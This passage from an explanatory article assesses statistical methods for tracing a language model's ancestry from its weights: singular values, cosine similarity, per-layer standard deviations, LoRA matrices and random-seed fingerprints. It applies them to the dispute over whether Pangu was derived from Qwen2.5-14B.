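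Singular values are not always the better choice, though. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested seven methods on small language models with about 30 million parameters and known ancestry. The distance between singular values had an AUC of 0.73, while a plain cosine similarity between the weights reached 1.0. Nobody had disguised these models, so their weights were still in the original order, which singular values discard.

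A later update from the accusers, in *LLM Fingerprint* (a copy of their code repository), reports that the query, key and value biases also have nearly identical profiles in Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B. But it again compares only normalised standard deviations per layer, so the same doubts apply. A match between the individual biases, allowing for reordering, would be much harder to explain by a common recipe.

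### Fine-tuning data and the random seed

The same statistic can also reflect something quite different from ancestry. Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, described each language model by seven standard deviations, one for each kind of matrix, pooled across all layers. For complete models, these seven numbers were similar within a family but differed between families, much as in the fingerprint.

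They then fine-tuned LLaMA3.2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B with *LoRA*, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. This time they took the standard deviations of $A$ and $B$. The profile now depended on the dataset, and the two models had nearly identical profiles after training on the same texts. A second description, based on grouping the matrices by their largest singular values, still depended on the original model.

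The two findings are consistent if we treat LoRA as having already subtracted the reference, since $W$ contains what the model inherited from its base and $BA$ contains only what fine-tuning added. The trace of the data is hard to see in the full weights, for the reason calculated above, but visible in $A$ and $B$. The evidence that the *content* of the texts causes the pattern is weak, however. Two models and two datasets give only four combinations, and if one dataset led to more training steps, the length of training could have produced the same difference. The seven numbers also pool all layers, so they cannot show which layers the effect comes from.

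Tong et al. report in *SeedPrints* (2026) that the random seed used for initialisation also leaves an identifying trace in a language model, which persists through large-scale pretraining and later adaptation. In experiments with LLaMA-style and Qwen-style designs, they could tell apart models with different seeds.

Standard deviations are unlikely to contain this identity. A matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 has about 26 million weights. When a program draws them at random, the standard deviation differs from one seed to the next by only about

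$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\times 26{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.014\%.$$

Training may enlarge such differences, but before it starts, two seeds give practically the same profile. A method that recognises the seed could therefore tell a copied model from a second run of the same recipe, which is the distinction at issue in the Pangu dispute.
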